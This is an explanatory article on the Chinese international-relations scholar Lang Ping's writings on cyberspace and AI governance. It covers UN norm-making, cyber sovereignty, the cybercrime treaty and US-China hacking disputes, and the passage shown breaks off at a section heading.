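# Lang Ping (郎平) on the Global Governance of Cyberspace and Artificial Intelligence

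## Who Lang Ping is and the debate Lang writes in

Lang Ping (郎平) is a Chinese scholar of international relations who studies how states, companies and international bodies make rules for cyberspace and artificial intelligence (AI). Lang works in Beijing at the Institute of World Economics and Politics, part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Lang is not the much better-known volleyball player and coach Lang Ping, whose name is written with the same two characters.

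Lang studied cyberspace before writing about AI. Governments had long argued over who should write the rules for a network that crosses national borders, and most of Lang's vocabulary comes from that debate. Readers who don't know the debate will find Lang's writing on AI hard to follow.

### Career and writings

In 2014 Lang was an associate researcher and deputy head of the institute's office of international political theory. By 2021 Lang held a higher rank, as senior fellow and head of the National Security Division. Those titles appear in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Global Governance in a Globalized World* (2021), the programme of a forum on the fiftieth anniversary of the People's Republic taking China's seat at the United Nations. Lang had five minutes as a discussant in an evening session on the changing global order. An author note in the first issue of *Global AI Innovative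 Governance* (2026), a journal from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives Lang's most recent title as Senior Fellow and Director of the Security Studies Division, which may well be the 2021 division under a new English name.

A Brazilian journal that reprinted an essay by Lang in 2025 described Lang as an associate researcher, but Lang was already a full researcher in 2021. At Chinese research institutes, a full researcher (研究员) is roughly equivalent to a professor, and an associate researcher (副研究员) ranks just below. The Brazilian editors probably used an old biography or a loose translation. English versions of these titles are unreliable. The 2021 programme, for example, gives two associate researchers the English title "Senior Research Fellow".

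Lang's main writings on the two subjects, in order of date:

- 2014: a journal article on how international rules for cyberspace form.
- 2019: Lang's *Developing ICT key to securing cyberspace* (2019), an article for the newspaper China Daily, which starts from three cyber-espionage cases that Chinese security authorities had just made public.
- 2021: a place in the ten-member expert group for Wuhan University's *网络主权* (2021) ("Sovereignty in Cyberspace"), a joint text by eight Chinese institutions, now in its third version.
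- 2024: a co-written study of companies in cyberspace governance and, by August, a short essay in Chinese whose title means "Preventing risk is the main goal of global AI governance".
- 2025: Lang's *Progressos, desafios e papel da China na governança global da inteligência artificial* (2025), the Brazilian reprint, which first came out in English in the Chinese magazine Contemporary World and deals with progress, obstacles and China's role in AI governance.
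- 2026: "Research Trends of Artificial Intelligence Governance by Think Tanks in the West", with the doctoral student Zhang Mengxi, a survey of 911 publications from seven think tanks. In the Chinese edition of the journal, *全球人工智能创新治理* (2026), the title has "American and Western" think tanks, which describes the sample better, since six of the seven are American.

Everything on this list up to 2021 concerns the internet, and most of it from 2024 on concerns AI. Lang's colleagues made the same shift at about the same time. Fifteen institutions sponsored the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, published in November 2024, and five of them had also sponsored the 2021 text on sovereignty. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences took part both times, in 2021 through its think tank, the National Institute for Global Strategy, and in 2024 through Lang's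 institute. In 2021 the institute's director was also the think tank's chief expert. Lang mentions that the sponsors presented the AI report at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, in a session on international norms in cyberspace.

Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, and Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, were in the 2021 expert group with Lang, and both have articles on AI in the same 2026 journal issue. These scholars belong to a fairly small circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a broad Chinese consensus than the number of names and institutions on a title page might suggest.

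### Reading a scholar of the Academy

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is China's leading state research body for the social sciences and humanities. It answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, and its duties include advising the government. Biographies in its programme for the 2021 forum show close contact between its senior staff and the country's leadership. Gao Peiyong, then a vice president of the Academy and a member of its Communist Party leadership group, had lectured three times at study sessions for party and state leaders. Zou Zhibo, a deputy director of Lang's institute, had earlier worked on nuclear strategy at an institute under the Ministry of Defence and had advised Chinese delegations in UN disarmament talks.

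Further down the hierarchy, scholars combine academic research with work for the state and the party. The University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' staff pages describe a specialist in great-power relations, at another of the Academy's institutes, who has eleven books and more than thirty journal articles. The same biography lists projects for the foreign and commerce ministries, the National Security Commission and the party's International Department. It also lists more than ten Academy awards for submitting information to the authorities, and a report on which central leaders wrote comments. Although this is not Lang's record, it shows what the Academy rewards, and that a scholar there can have important readers who never appear in a citation count.

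In Lang's published texts, three kinds of writing sit side by side, sometimes on one page, and they call for different treatment.

Some of Lang's writing is analysis. It makes claims about causes that anyone can check against events, and their truth doesn't depend on who employs Lang. For example, the 2025 essay argues that governments that put national competitiveness and deterrence first will show less initiative in global AI governance.

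Some of it is advice to Beijing. Lang and Zhang state that they surveyed Western think tanks to draw lessons for China, and in 2019 Lang concluded from the espionage cases that China had no choice but to strengthen its cybersecurity. These passages start from China's interests, so a reader with other interests can accept the facts and still reject the recommendation. Jin Li, the president of Fudan University, also states the policy aim openly, writing in the opening message of the 2026 journal that it should combine theory with "policy contribution" and advance a Chinese approach to AI governance.

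The rest restates the government's position. Lang writes that the international community has widely acclaimed China's efforts on AI governance, but offers no evidence. Lang then paraphrases the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of principles that President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Lang also counts the 2024 research report among China's contributions, without mentioning that Lang's own institute was one of its sponsors. Passages like these are a good guide to what Beijing wants others to believe, but poor evidence of whether it is true.

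Omissions are harder to spot. In the same essay, Lang describes how American and European policies create difficulties for global rules, but does not say that any Chinese policy does.

American research institutes are also close to government. Lang and Zhang point out that the RAND Corporation has close ties with the US military, and that researchers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology serve as fellows in federal departments. But they also cite Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who publicly attacked an executive order on AI the same month President Trump signed it. A scholar at the Academy is unlikely to publicly attack a decision by China's top leaders that way. Readers can therefore learn little from praise for official policy in Lang's texts. Passages where Lang names a difficulty that official statements leave out deserve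 more weight.

### Norms and the UN expert groups

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, and the actors in Lang's work are mostly states. It need not be legally binding. A state that breaks a non-binding norm risks criticism, lost trust and perhaps retaliation, but not the legal claims it would face from other parties for breaching a treaty it had ratified. Diplomats often turn to norms for new technologies because norms need no ratification and governments will accept a voluntary text sooner than a binding one. But a government can sign up to a voluntary norm without changing its behaviour.

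Many of the norms that states have agreed on for cyberspace come from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a name that covers six successive groups between 2004 and 2021. The UN General Assembly requested each group, and the governments with a seat chose their own experts. The early groups had 15 experts and the last two had 25. The groups worked by consensus, so a single member could block a report, as happened in the rounds that ended in 2005 and 2017.

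The other four rounds produced reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. In 2013 the experts agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace, and that state sovereignty and the norms and principles that flow from it apply there too. Wuhan University and its co-sponsors cite the report's sentence on sovereignty as support for the Chinese position. In 2015 the experts added eleven voluntary norms, for example that a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of its legal obligations. The 2021 report explained in more detail how to apply these norms.

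Even with 25 members, the group did not include most of the world's governments. In 2018, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly created a working group open to every UN member, and the two groups worked in parallel from 2019.

### Cyber sovereignty and two models of governance

Cyber sovereignty is the claim that a state's authority over its territory extends to the networks, data and online activity there. Wuhan University and its co-sponsors define it as "internal supremacy and external independence" over all three and treat it as a binding rule of international law.

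Sovereignty online can mean two different things. The first is that states must not break into or damage networks on another country's territory. Several Western governments accept such a rule, and the Chinese experts could quote Dutch and German position papers in its favour. The second is that a government may choose how to run the internet in its own country, including what people may publish on it, without outside interference. Western governments and human rights organisations resist this idea, chiefly because it can be used to defend censorship. A government can therefore accept the rule against intrusion and reject the claim over content, and the GGE's sentence on sovereignty, which China and the United States both accepted, doesn't settle the matter. The Chinese experts concede that states define sovereignty online differently and disagree about what violates it.

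There is also a dispute between two models over who should write the rules. Under multistakeholder governance, governments share the work with companies, engineers and civil society. Much of the internet's technical core runs this way. For example, ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates domain names, and governments advise its board without controlling it. The United States, the European Union, Japan and most large internet companies support this model. They argue that rules made without the private firms that own most of the networks, or the engineers who understand them, would work badly. They also argue that a mixed system makes it harder for governments to take control of the internet. Critics reply that the people with the time, money and expertise to take part come mostly from rich countries, above all the United States.

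Under multilateral governance, governments make the rules, usually through the UN. China and Russia are its chief advocates. With other states, they proposed an international code of conduct for information security in 2011 and again in 2015, in which they reaffirmed that authority over public policy for the internet is a sovereign right of states. Wuhan University and its co-sponsors note that governments had already adopted this phrase in 2003 at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference. The model appeals to poorer countries because each has a formally equal seat at the UN and few have a large technology company. Its weaknesses are that governments negotiate slowly and that it leaves little room for anyone whom a government does not choose to represent.

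The two camps differ less in practice than in name. The governments that defend the multistakeholder model also negotiated in the GGE, where only states had seats, and the Chinese experts call for both "multilateral and multi-party participation". The two sides disagree about who makes the final decision when participants disagree. On public policy, China gives that role to governments.

The same dispute now extends to AI, with more parties involved. In *Global AI Innovative Governance*, Li Yan describes the UN as the leading platform, but the G7, the G20, a series of summits hosted by Britain, South Korea, France and India, and technology companies also play a part. Some of these companies hold powers that only states used to have. In 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other participants. Xu Peixi,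 writing in the same issue, is cautious about how far internet governance can serve as a guide for AI. The UN's record on the internet shows that long dialogue can gradually yield shared concepts and working institutions. Xu expects AI to be harder because the security risks are more pronounced, the technical threshold is higher and the great powers compete more intensely. Xu thinks a comparably stable set of rules will take much longer.

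## How rules form in cyberspace and why governance is fragmented

In a 2014 article, Lang tries to explain why rules for the internet have been slow to form. Lang starts from the threats governments face online, because what they want from each other depends on the threat.

### Four threats

Lang sorts the threats into organised crime, terrorism, low-level conflict between states (hostile acts that stay below the level of war) and cyber war. Lang argues that cooperation dominates against crime and terrorism, while rivalry dominates in low-level conflict and cyber war. A gang that empties bank accounts harms nearly every country it reaches, so most governments lose little by agreeing to a rule against it. But governments want to be able to break into foreign networks themselves, and a rule against doing so would take that tool away.

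If Lang is right, binding rules should come first for crime and last for war, and so far they have. The Council of Europe opened a cybercrime treaty for signature in Budapest in 2001, and the UN General Assembly adopted a worldwide one in December 2024. The UN convention obliges its members to outlaw acts such as hacking and online fraud and to help one another collect electronic evidence. It takes effect once forty states have ratified it. No comparable treaty limits what armies and intelligence services do online.

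The UN convention was contentious, though. Russia refused to join the Budapest treaty because it objected to a clause that lets investigators reach some data in another country without asking its government. It proposed a UN treaty instead, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted to start negotiations by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Most Western governments voted against, but they later took part and accepted the final text. Human rights organisations and large technology companies still opposed it. Their main complaint was that states can request evidence on any offence with a maximum sentence of four years or more, and that some governments punish criticism that severely. More than sixty states signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not.

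Terrorism fits Lang's scheme less well. Governments condemn it in general but disagree about who is a terrorist, and the UN has never agreed on a full legal definition. During the cybercrime talks, some states wanted to add offences linked to terrorism and extremism, but negotiators left them out of the final list.

The four categories also overlap. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. A theft by government hackers is both organised crime and low-level conflict, and a treaty that relies on cooperation between police forces is of little use when the suspect works for the state.

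### The first stage of a norm's life

To describe how far rule-making had come, Lang borrows the norm life cycle, which the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out in 1998. It has three stages:

1. A norm emerges. Committed promoters, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that some behaviour is wrong.
2. The norm spreads. Once enough states have accepted it, others follow, largely because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society.
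3. States take the norm for granted. Officials comply out of habit, and hardly anybody argues about it any more.

A tipping point separates the first stage from the second. Finnemore and Sikkink put it at roughly a third of all states adopting the norm. They add that some states count for more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For a ban on landmines, these are the countries that make and use landmines.

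In 2014 Lang placed cyberspace at the first stage, and judged by states' conduct, that still looks about right for military matters. Formal endorsement has gone much further. In 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the GGE's eleven voluntary norms, and in 2021 the working group open to every UN member reaffirmed them by consensus. That support far exceeds Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of the world's states, and it includes the states with the strongest hackers. But the threshold works best when joining requires a government to act. A government that signed the landmine treaty had to destroy its stocks. Endorsing a voluntary cyber norm requires no such action, so the number of endorsements is a poor measure of how far the norm has spread.

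Lang also cites a precedent from 1865. Until then, a telegram crossing Europe could stop at a border, where a clerk wrote it out and carried it to the neighbouring country's office. That year, twenty European states met in Paris, agreed on common procedures and tariffs, and founded the International Telegraph Union, which is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency.

The telegraph precedent shows that rivals can agree on how to connect, but it is much weaker evidence that they can agree on rules against attacking each other. Each state was better off inside the connected network than outside it, which made the agreement nearly self-enforcing. But the same states gave up very little on security. The 1865 convention let each government stop any private telegram it considered dangerous to the state or contrary to its laws or public order, and suspend the service altogether.

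### Bargaining over technical control

Lang follows the rivalry between states through two disputes, one over technical control of the internet and one over military security.

The technical dispute centred on ICANN. When Lang wrote, ICANN managed the top level of the domain name system under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Many governments disliked depending on Washington's restraint, though no one had shown that it had used the contract to cut a country off. Some wanted to move part of the work to the ITU, where each state has one vote.

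The two sides met in Dubai in December 2012, at an ITU conference to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states backed proposals that would have given governments an explicit role in running the internet. The final text left these proposals out but included an article on spam and came with a non-binding resolution on the ITU's role in internet matters. The United States objected even to these. Eighty-nine states signed, including Russia and China, and 55 did not, including the United States and most of Europe.

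The Dubai vote is good evidence for Lang's view that power shapes the rules, because the majority could not make the minority apply the result. The story became more complicated in 2016, when the US government let its contract with ICANN lapse and gave up its supervisory role. It handed that role to the companies, engineers, user groups and governments that already took part in ICANN, and refused to hand it to any organisation run by governments. The critics won an end to Washington's special position but did not get the intergovernmental control many of them had wanted. ICANN remains a Californian corporation under American law.

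### Bargaining over military security

Russia started the military dispute in 1998 with a draft General Assembly resolution on information technology and international security. Lang divides the American response into three phases, which are visible in the voting record. From 1998 to 2004, the Assembly adopted Russia's yearly text without a vote, and the United States went along with little interest. From 2005 to 2008, the United States voted against it, and in 2005 it was the only country to do so. It dropped its opposition in 2009 and co-sponsored the resolution in 2010. By then, large cyberattacks had hit Estonia and Georgia, and Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush.

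The United States changed its position without accepting Russia's norm. Russia had wanted new treaty law for "information weapons", while the United States wanted states to confirm that existing international law already applied. Finnemore and Sikkink's model works best when one group promotes a norm and tries to persuade others, but in cyberspace rival promoters used the same UN process to push different norms.

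Lang dates the code of conduct proposed by China, Russia and two Central Asian states to 2012, but the four governments sent it to the UN Secretary-General in September 2011. The error doesn't damage Lang's argument, but the correct date shows that the code cannot have been a reaction to the Dubai conference, which took place more than a year later. There was enough diplomacy around the conference that Kavanagh, Maurer and Tikk-Ringas (2014) surveyed the years 2011 to 2013 alone in *Baseline Review ICT-Related Processes & Events Implications for International and Regional Security*.

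### Red lines before definitions

Lang advises starting with red lines that all sides share and leaving definitions for later. American officials spoke of "cybersecurity", meaning the safety of networks and data. Russian and Chinese officials spoke of "information security", which also includes content that a government regards as a threat. Negotiators can spend years settling on a term, because the choice decides much of what the rules will cover. They may find it easier to agree that certain acts are unacceptable, whatever those acts are called.

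Lang gives two examples, botnets and critical infrastructure. A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker has secretly taken over, often in dozens of countries. The attacker may be in one state, the control servers in another and the victim in a third. No police force can reach all the parts, and every country has infected machines it would like to clean up, which makes botnets a promising place to start. In 2014 the FBI and partners in more than ten countries broke up GameOver Zeus, a botnet built mainly to steal banking details, but they never arrested the Russian American prosecutors accused of running it.

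The example has since become less convincing. In early 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that it had disrupted two botnets made of hijacked home and office routers. It attributed one to hackers working for the Chinese state and the other to Russian military intelligence. Both governments have denied such accusations. If the accusations are right, some states find botnets useful, and the shared interest Lang counted on is weaker than it seemed.

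On critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, the experts roughly followed Lang's advice to postpone definitions. They adopted the 2015 norm against damaging it without ever agreeing on a common list of what it includes. Each government decides for itself. In January 2017, for example, the United States added its election systems. The norm also refers to legal obligations, but states still disagree about what those are. The postponed questions come up again whenever someone accuses a state of violating the norm.

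### Do unenforced norms restrain anyone?

An obvious objection is that states ignore norms that nobody enforces, and Chinese scholars raise it too. In *网络空间技术标准建设及其对国际宏观规则制定的启示* (on the lessons of technical standards for broader international rule-making), Geng Zhao (2021) writes that existing international rules for cyberspace have limited force and are hard to put into practice. Geng, who teaches at the Communist Party school in Shanghai, blames geopolitical conflict and differing ideas of governance.

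Plenty of evidence supports the objection. The United States, Russia and China all had experts in the group that wrote the norms, and all three have been accused of hacking other countries. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the new norms, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers had placed themselves inside American energy, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for a future conflict. In October 2025 China accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. Russia and China deny the charges against them.

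Lang replies that talks work slowly, by creating a sense of responsibility among participating states. There is some evidence for this too. Governments accused of attacking power grids deny it rather than claim a right to do so. When the European Union blamed Russia in 2022 for an attack on a satellite network, it appealed to expectations of responsible behaviour that all UN members, including Russia, had set. A shared standard makes such accusations easier to bring. But a government may also deny an attack just to avoid retaliation, so denials are ambiguous evidence of a sense of responsibility.

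The talks have been surprisingly durable. The GGE round that ended in 2017 collapsed, chiefly over how the law of war, self-defence and countermeasures apply online, where Lang's scheme would predict trouble. Yet the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2021. A second open working group started that year and kept meeting through Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It set up a directory of contact points so that governments can reach each other in an incident. In July 2025 it finished with a consensus report that replaced temporary groups with a permanent "Global Mechanism", with yearly plenary sessions and a review every five years. To get consensus, states dropped a proposed group devoted to international law, and they did not settle whether cyberspace needs a new binding treaty.

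This supports Lang's view that the process survives but leaves the larger claim unproven. A sense of responsibility should eventually lead states to forgo attacks they could have carried out, but outsiders can rarely observe that restraint. Lang also sets no date by which the effect should appear, so any amount of bad behaviour is compatible with the theory.

Geng looks to technical standards, where international rules do work. A global supply chain gives manufacturers a reason to want common standards, non-state bodies control many of the internet's core resources, and the organisations that write standards have learned to coordinate. Geng thinks the makers of political rules could learn from these methods. The comparison is useful, but much of the success of technical standards comes from incentives. A device has to follow the internet's protocols to connect, while a state can break a norm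 against sabotage, stay online and may gain from the sabotage.

### What companies can and cannot do

Companies write many of those standards and own most of the networks, so they might succeed where governments are stuck. *Tech Enterprises and the Construction of International Order in Cyberspace* (Yang Le and Lang, 2024) examines this possibility by comparing three firms that have promoted security norms: Microsoft, Siemens and Huawei. The firms come from different countries, promoted norms in different ways and succeeded to different degrees. Yang works at Tsinghua University's journalism school, and the article appeared in the journal of Lang's institute.

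The findings are mixed:

- The leading companies have developed mature methods for promoting norms, but have trouble getting the rest of their industry to adopt them.
- Norms that companies are supposed to carry out do better than norms that states are supposed to carry out.
- Company proposals can enter negotiations led by states, where digital competition and geopolitics then affect their chances.

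The second finding is the most interesting, and the public record of the three firms makes it plausible. In 2017 Microsoft called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", in which governments would promise not to attack companies or critical infrastructure, but governments have not negotiated one. In 2018 Siemens and several partners launched the Charter of Trust, a set of security principles for business, and in 2019 Siemens began writing minimum security requirements into new contracts with suppliers. A supplier that refuses these requirements can lose Siemens as a customer, whereas Microsoft has no such leverage over an army.

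Huawei's case shows how much a company's nationality matters. The company published security papers, called for common international standards and in 2019 opened a centre in Brussels where customers could inspect its products. In 2020 Britain nevertheless ordered its telecoms operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The decision followed new American sanctions that threatened Huawei's supply of chips, a problem that no security standard could have solved.

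Three large companies are a small sample, and they differ in product and size as well as nationality, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one factor. All three actively promote norms, so studying them tells us little about the many firms that never tried. The Chinese abstract says that companies have a growing ability and motivation to promote norms, while the English one adds that their power to shape the international order independently "is still limited". Yang and Lang conclude that states and companies should connect their norms and promote them together. That requires governments to let companies take part in the negotiations. In 2022 Russia used the right of any UN member to object to keep a long list of outside organisations out of the formal sessions of the cyber working group, and Ukraine blocked several Russian organisations.

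### Many forums and no one in charge

The disputes Lang describes take place in ICANN, the ITU and the General Assembly. Engineers write the internet's protocols in another body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the police work under the cybercrime treaties. Regional groups such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation have their own agreements. The four threats help explain this fragmentation. If states have different partners and opponents for each problem, they have little reason to take all their problems to the same forum.

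Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources, where agreements on farming, trade, patents and biodiversity all applied to the same seeds. They noticed that negotiators in such a field always start with existing rules, and that governments go "forum shopping" for the body most likely to give them what they want. Russia did this on cybercrime when it stayed out of the Budapest treaty and obtained another one at the UN.

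Joseph Nye applied the idea to cyberspace in 2014, the year of Lang's article. He compared the rules for different problems by their depth, their breadth, the mix of actors involved and how well those actors comply. He found much stronger rules for domain names than for war or espionage. On this view, a single treaty for all of cyberspace is unlikely, and a loose set of institutions may even be better, since failure in one need not stop work in the others. Domain name registration, for example, continued after the ITU's split in Dubai. Lawyers still use the term, as in Al Asyari's 2025 doctoral thesis on cyberspace governance, *Easternisation of International Law*.

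A loose system has drawbacks too. A small foreign ministry can't send experts to every meeting, and a powerful state that loses in one forum can try again elsewhere. In its 2023 white paper, *China's Law-Based Cyberspace Governance in the New Era*, the Chinese government promises to safeguard "the international system with the United Nations at its core". Recent UN decisions have reduced fragmentation on military security, where one permanent mechanism has replaced two parallel groups, but increased it on crime, where there are now two major treaties open to states on every continent instead of one.

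Other Chinese scholars emphasize different causes. Wang Mingguo, who had earlier written on regime complexity in general, treated cyberspace in a 2015 article as an institutional problem and looked to emerging countries for a solution. Lang had emphasized rivalry between states in 2014. Reforming the institutions should help a good deal if they are at fault, but if the cause is rivalry, states will carry it into any new body they create, as Russia and the United States did in the UN groups.

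Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai-based specialist in cyberspace governance, is closer to Lang. *Security Dilemmas, Evolutionary Order of Cyberspace, and the Chinese Solution* describes a field that has grown from the technical management of the internet into politics, security and economics. Lu sees the main task as coordinating competing national interests with several models of governance. In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when steps that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to others, which respond in kind. This idea adds to Lang's account of rivalry because it means that two states can end up in a cyber arms race even if neither wants to attack. For example, a government that enters a foreign network to watch for coming attacks looks to the network's owner much like one preparing an attack.

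Cai Cuihong and Zhang Luyao (2023), in *系统性困境与方向选择* ("Systemic Dilemma and Choice of Direction"), connect the institutional and political explanations. They argue that governance has slowed because states are at once forming rival camps, treating more issues as security matters, and fragmenting the system. Existing institutions no longer match the conditions they work in, and the gap may widen. Their account seems to describe the 2020s better than Lang's 2014 scheme, which placed rivalry mainly under conflict and war. Once a government treats telecoms equipment or data as a security question, rivalry spreads into areas where states used to cooperate.

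Cai's later article, *人工智能时代网络空间的本体重构与治理转型* (on how AI changes the nature of cyberspace and its governance), argues that autonomous AI agents operating across borders put further strain on rules for cyberspace, which depend on identifying the actor and assigning responsibility for the act. Both become harder with such agents, since a harmful act may have no clear human author and responsibility may be scattered among the makers of the model, the owners of the data and the platform. Cai therefore wants governance to shape how systems behave before they act. The UN norms would be hard to adapt to that, because they mostly cover what states should refrain from and how they should respond after something has gone wrong.

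## Sovereignty, data rules and competition with the United States

In the 2014 article, Lang examined one dispute between China and the United States in detail. On 19 May 2014 the US Department of Justice announced that it had charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army with breaking into the networks of five American companies and a trade union. The United States had never before charged another state's officers with this kind of hacking.

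### Two ways to settle a spying dispute

According to the indictment, the officers stole information that Chinese competitors could use. They allegedly took pipe designs from the nuclear firm Westinghouse while it was working with a Chinese state company on new power plants, and cost data from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld while it was losing sales to cheaper Chinese panels. Washington distinguishes such theft from spying on foreign governments, which it does itself, but Beijing rejected the distinction. Beijing could also point to documents leaked by Edward Snowden showing that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. Zhu Qichao's article on the strategic contest over cybersecurity, *中美网络安全战略博弈* (2014), describes the year between Snowden's first disclosures and the indictment as a long-distance shouting match that had reached white heat.

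China called the charges fabricated, summoned the American ambassador and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. The group had first met only ten months earlier, and Zhou Qi and Wang Xiaofeng (2013), in *网络安全与中美新型大国关系*, had taken that meeting as a sign that the two governments were looking for a shared way to handle the problem. Within days of the indictment Beijing also announced security checks on imported and domestic technology for important networks. But some contact continued, and in December 2014 China's chief internet regulator, Lu Wei (2014), gave American officials and executives in Washington a speech titled *Mutual Trust through Communication, Cooperation through Win-Win*.

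Lang thought the governments could negotiate over how much spying each would tolerate, or one of them could bring a dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

A WTO case would have produced a ruling, and a country that wins a case can eventually impose trade penalties. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property obliges members to protect trade secrets, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers what a government steals abroad. The agreement also has a security exception, and the complainant might have to reveal how it traced the hackers. The United States never brought such a case. In 2018 it listed Chinese hacking among its reasons for new tariffs, which it imposed without going through the WTO. A WTO panel ruled in 2020 that the tariffs broke the rules. The United States appealed, but the appeal could not be heard because Washington had blocked the appointment of judges to the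 WTO's appeals body.

Talks got further, but only under the threat of sanctions. In August 2015 American newspapers reported that President Obama's administration was preparing them against Chinese companies. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. The G20 endorsed the same rule in November. The understanding ruled out only this kind of theft and did not restrict other espionage. It fits Lang's general advice to agree on red lines before definitions.

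The 2015 commitment seems to have held for a while. The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The indictment of the five officers, who have never stood trial, may have had some effect, as may Xi's reorganisation of the army, which brought scattered hacking units under tighter control. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign against technology companies, and said that it violated the commitment. China denied this. Lang was right that the two sides could find a tolerable limit, but they had no agreed way to check whether either had crossed it.

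### Technology as the basis of security

Lang's 2019 newspaper article describes a weakness that no agreement with Washington would fix: China's say in the rules of cyberspace lags behind its national power and number of users. Lang attributes this to a late start. China connected to the internet in 1994 but took part in governing it only from the start of the 2000s, when others had already settled much of the technical system. Lang sees the biggest gap in technical governance, meaning protocols, domain names and addresses. In Lang's view, China has already achieved its main aim on social policy, which was to be heard, but still needs more influence on security.

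Lang says China should aim to protect its sovereignty and security, protect its development interests, and contribute more to the rest of the world. Security is Lang's first priority, and it depends on China having its own core technology. A country that relies on foreign chips and software has to trust suppliers whose governments may be its rivals. It also has less influence over rules, because states with advanced technology have more to bargain with.

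Events supported the article's point about supply. About three weeks after it appeared, the US government barred American firms from selling technology to Huawei without a licence. Huawei lost Google's apps and later its main source of advanced chips. Its phone business shrank drastically until it made a comeback in 2023 with a processor made in China.

The argument is weaker on espionage, where the article starts. Buying Chinese products protects against a foreign supplier's back door, but domestic products have flaws too, and administrators make mistakes. In 2022 someone offered for sale what appeared to be Shanghai police records on as many as a billion people. Security researchers blamed a database left open on a Chinese company's cloud service.

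Lang's conclusion is also close to official policy. Brookings (2021), the Washington think tank, quotes Xi as saying that "money cannot buy core technologies". It also reports that Beijing tells foreigners who distrust Huawei to follow market principles and calls their fears "lame excuses", while telling Chinese audiences that networks are too important to leave to the market and that foreign equipment is a risk. Lang's article has the same difficulty. If dependence on a rival's technology is dangerous for China, it is also dangerous for a country that buys its 5G network from Huawei, and Lang doesn't explain why the reasoning should apply only to China.

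### Four rights and four duties

Lang lists sovereignty first among China's aims but never defines it in the 2019 article. The fullest account is in the joint text *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* of September 2021. The experts who worked on it with Lang included Nicholas Tsagourias, a British law professor at Sheffield, so its wording can't be credited to Lang alone.

Wuhan University and its co-sponsors derive four rights from a state's supremacy at home and independence abroad:

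- Independence: a state chooses its own path of development, model of governance and internet policies.
- Equality: it takes part in making international rules on the same footing as others.
- Jurisdiction: it can legislate, administer and judge at home, and can reach activities abroad that have a "genuine and substantial connection" to it.
- Defence: it can build up its security and protect itself within the limits of the UN Charter.

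A state's duties are to stay out of other countries' networks and internal affairs, to not knowingly let others use its territory for harmful operations, and to protect the lawful interests of people and organisations online. The text goes much further on spying than Xi and Obama did in 2015. It prohibits all "cyber surveillance, theft or sabotage", whether the purpose is commercial or not. No major power follows such a ban, including China if the American accusations are even partly true.

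The experts apply sovereignty to four layers of the internet: physical equipment, technical standards, applications and society. They place data mainly in the application layer. There, a state may protect data from theft, especially data that concerns national security, and takes part in international coordination on cross-border data. The text sets no rule for how freely data should cross borders. It describes "data sovereignty" as a response to the strategic value of data and gives European examples, including the EU's data strategy and its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. It doesn't mention China's Data Security Law, which had taken effect four weeks earlier. The French research institute Ifri (2022) calls China's rules on handling data and sending it abroad "increasingly onerous".

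### Censorship and a divided internet

Critics say that sovereignty in this sense gives governments permission to censor and splits the internet into national pieces. The experts answer that it "does not mean sealing off the cyberspace or breaking it up". They say a state has to promote openness and freedom while keeping order, and should avoid fragmentation. Nor should it use sovereignty as a pretext for isolating other countries, politicizing security or disrupting normal business in network equipment. They do not name the United States, but the last items closely match China's complaints about the treatment of Huawei.

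This answer works better for technology than for content. The text allows states to set their own technical standards as long as networks can work together, and China's networks use the same basic protocols and domain name system as everyone else's. For content, the right of independence excludes "any external interference", so nobody outside a country could hold its government to the duty of openness. The experts weaken the answer further by citing two laws as ordinary exercises of sovereignty, a Vietnamese one that bans distorting history and offending religion, and a Russian one meant to keep the country's internet running without foreign servers.

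The two language versions also differ, with the English describing a narrower state power. In the Chinese version, a state may manage and "guide" the spread of information at home "according to law", and may stop foreign organisations from spreading false material that endangers security or public order. The English version refers to "national and international law", leaves out the guiding, and restricts foreign material only if it "seriously damages" security and public interests.

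Qiu Jing (2023), who works at Lang's institute, examines the competition over values in *数字时代中美价值观竞争透视*. Qiu contrasts Chinese positions, such as content management and data security, with American ones, such as free speech and the free flow of data. Qiu argues that the United States stirs up this contest to make its measures against Chinese technology look legitimate. That may be partly true, but US criticism of Chinese censorship can still be right even if the motive is selfish.

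### Three poles
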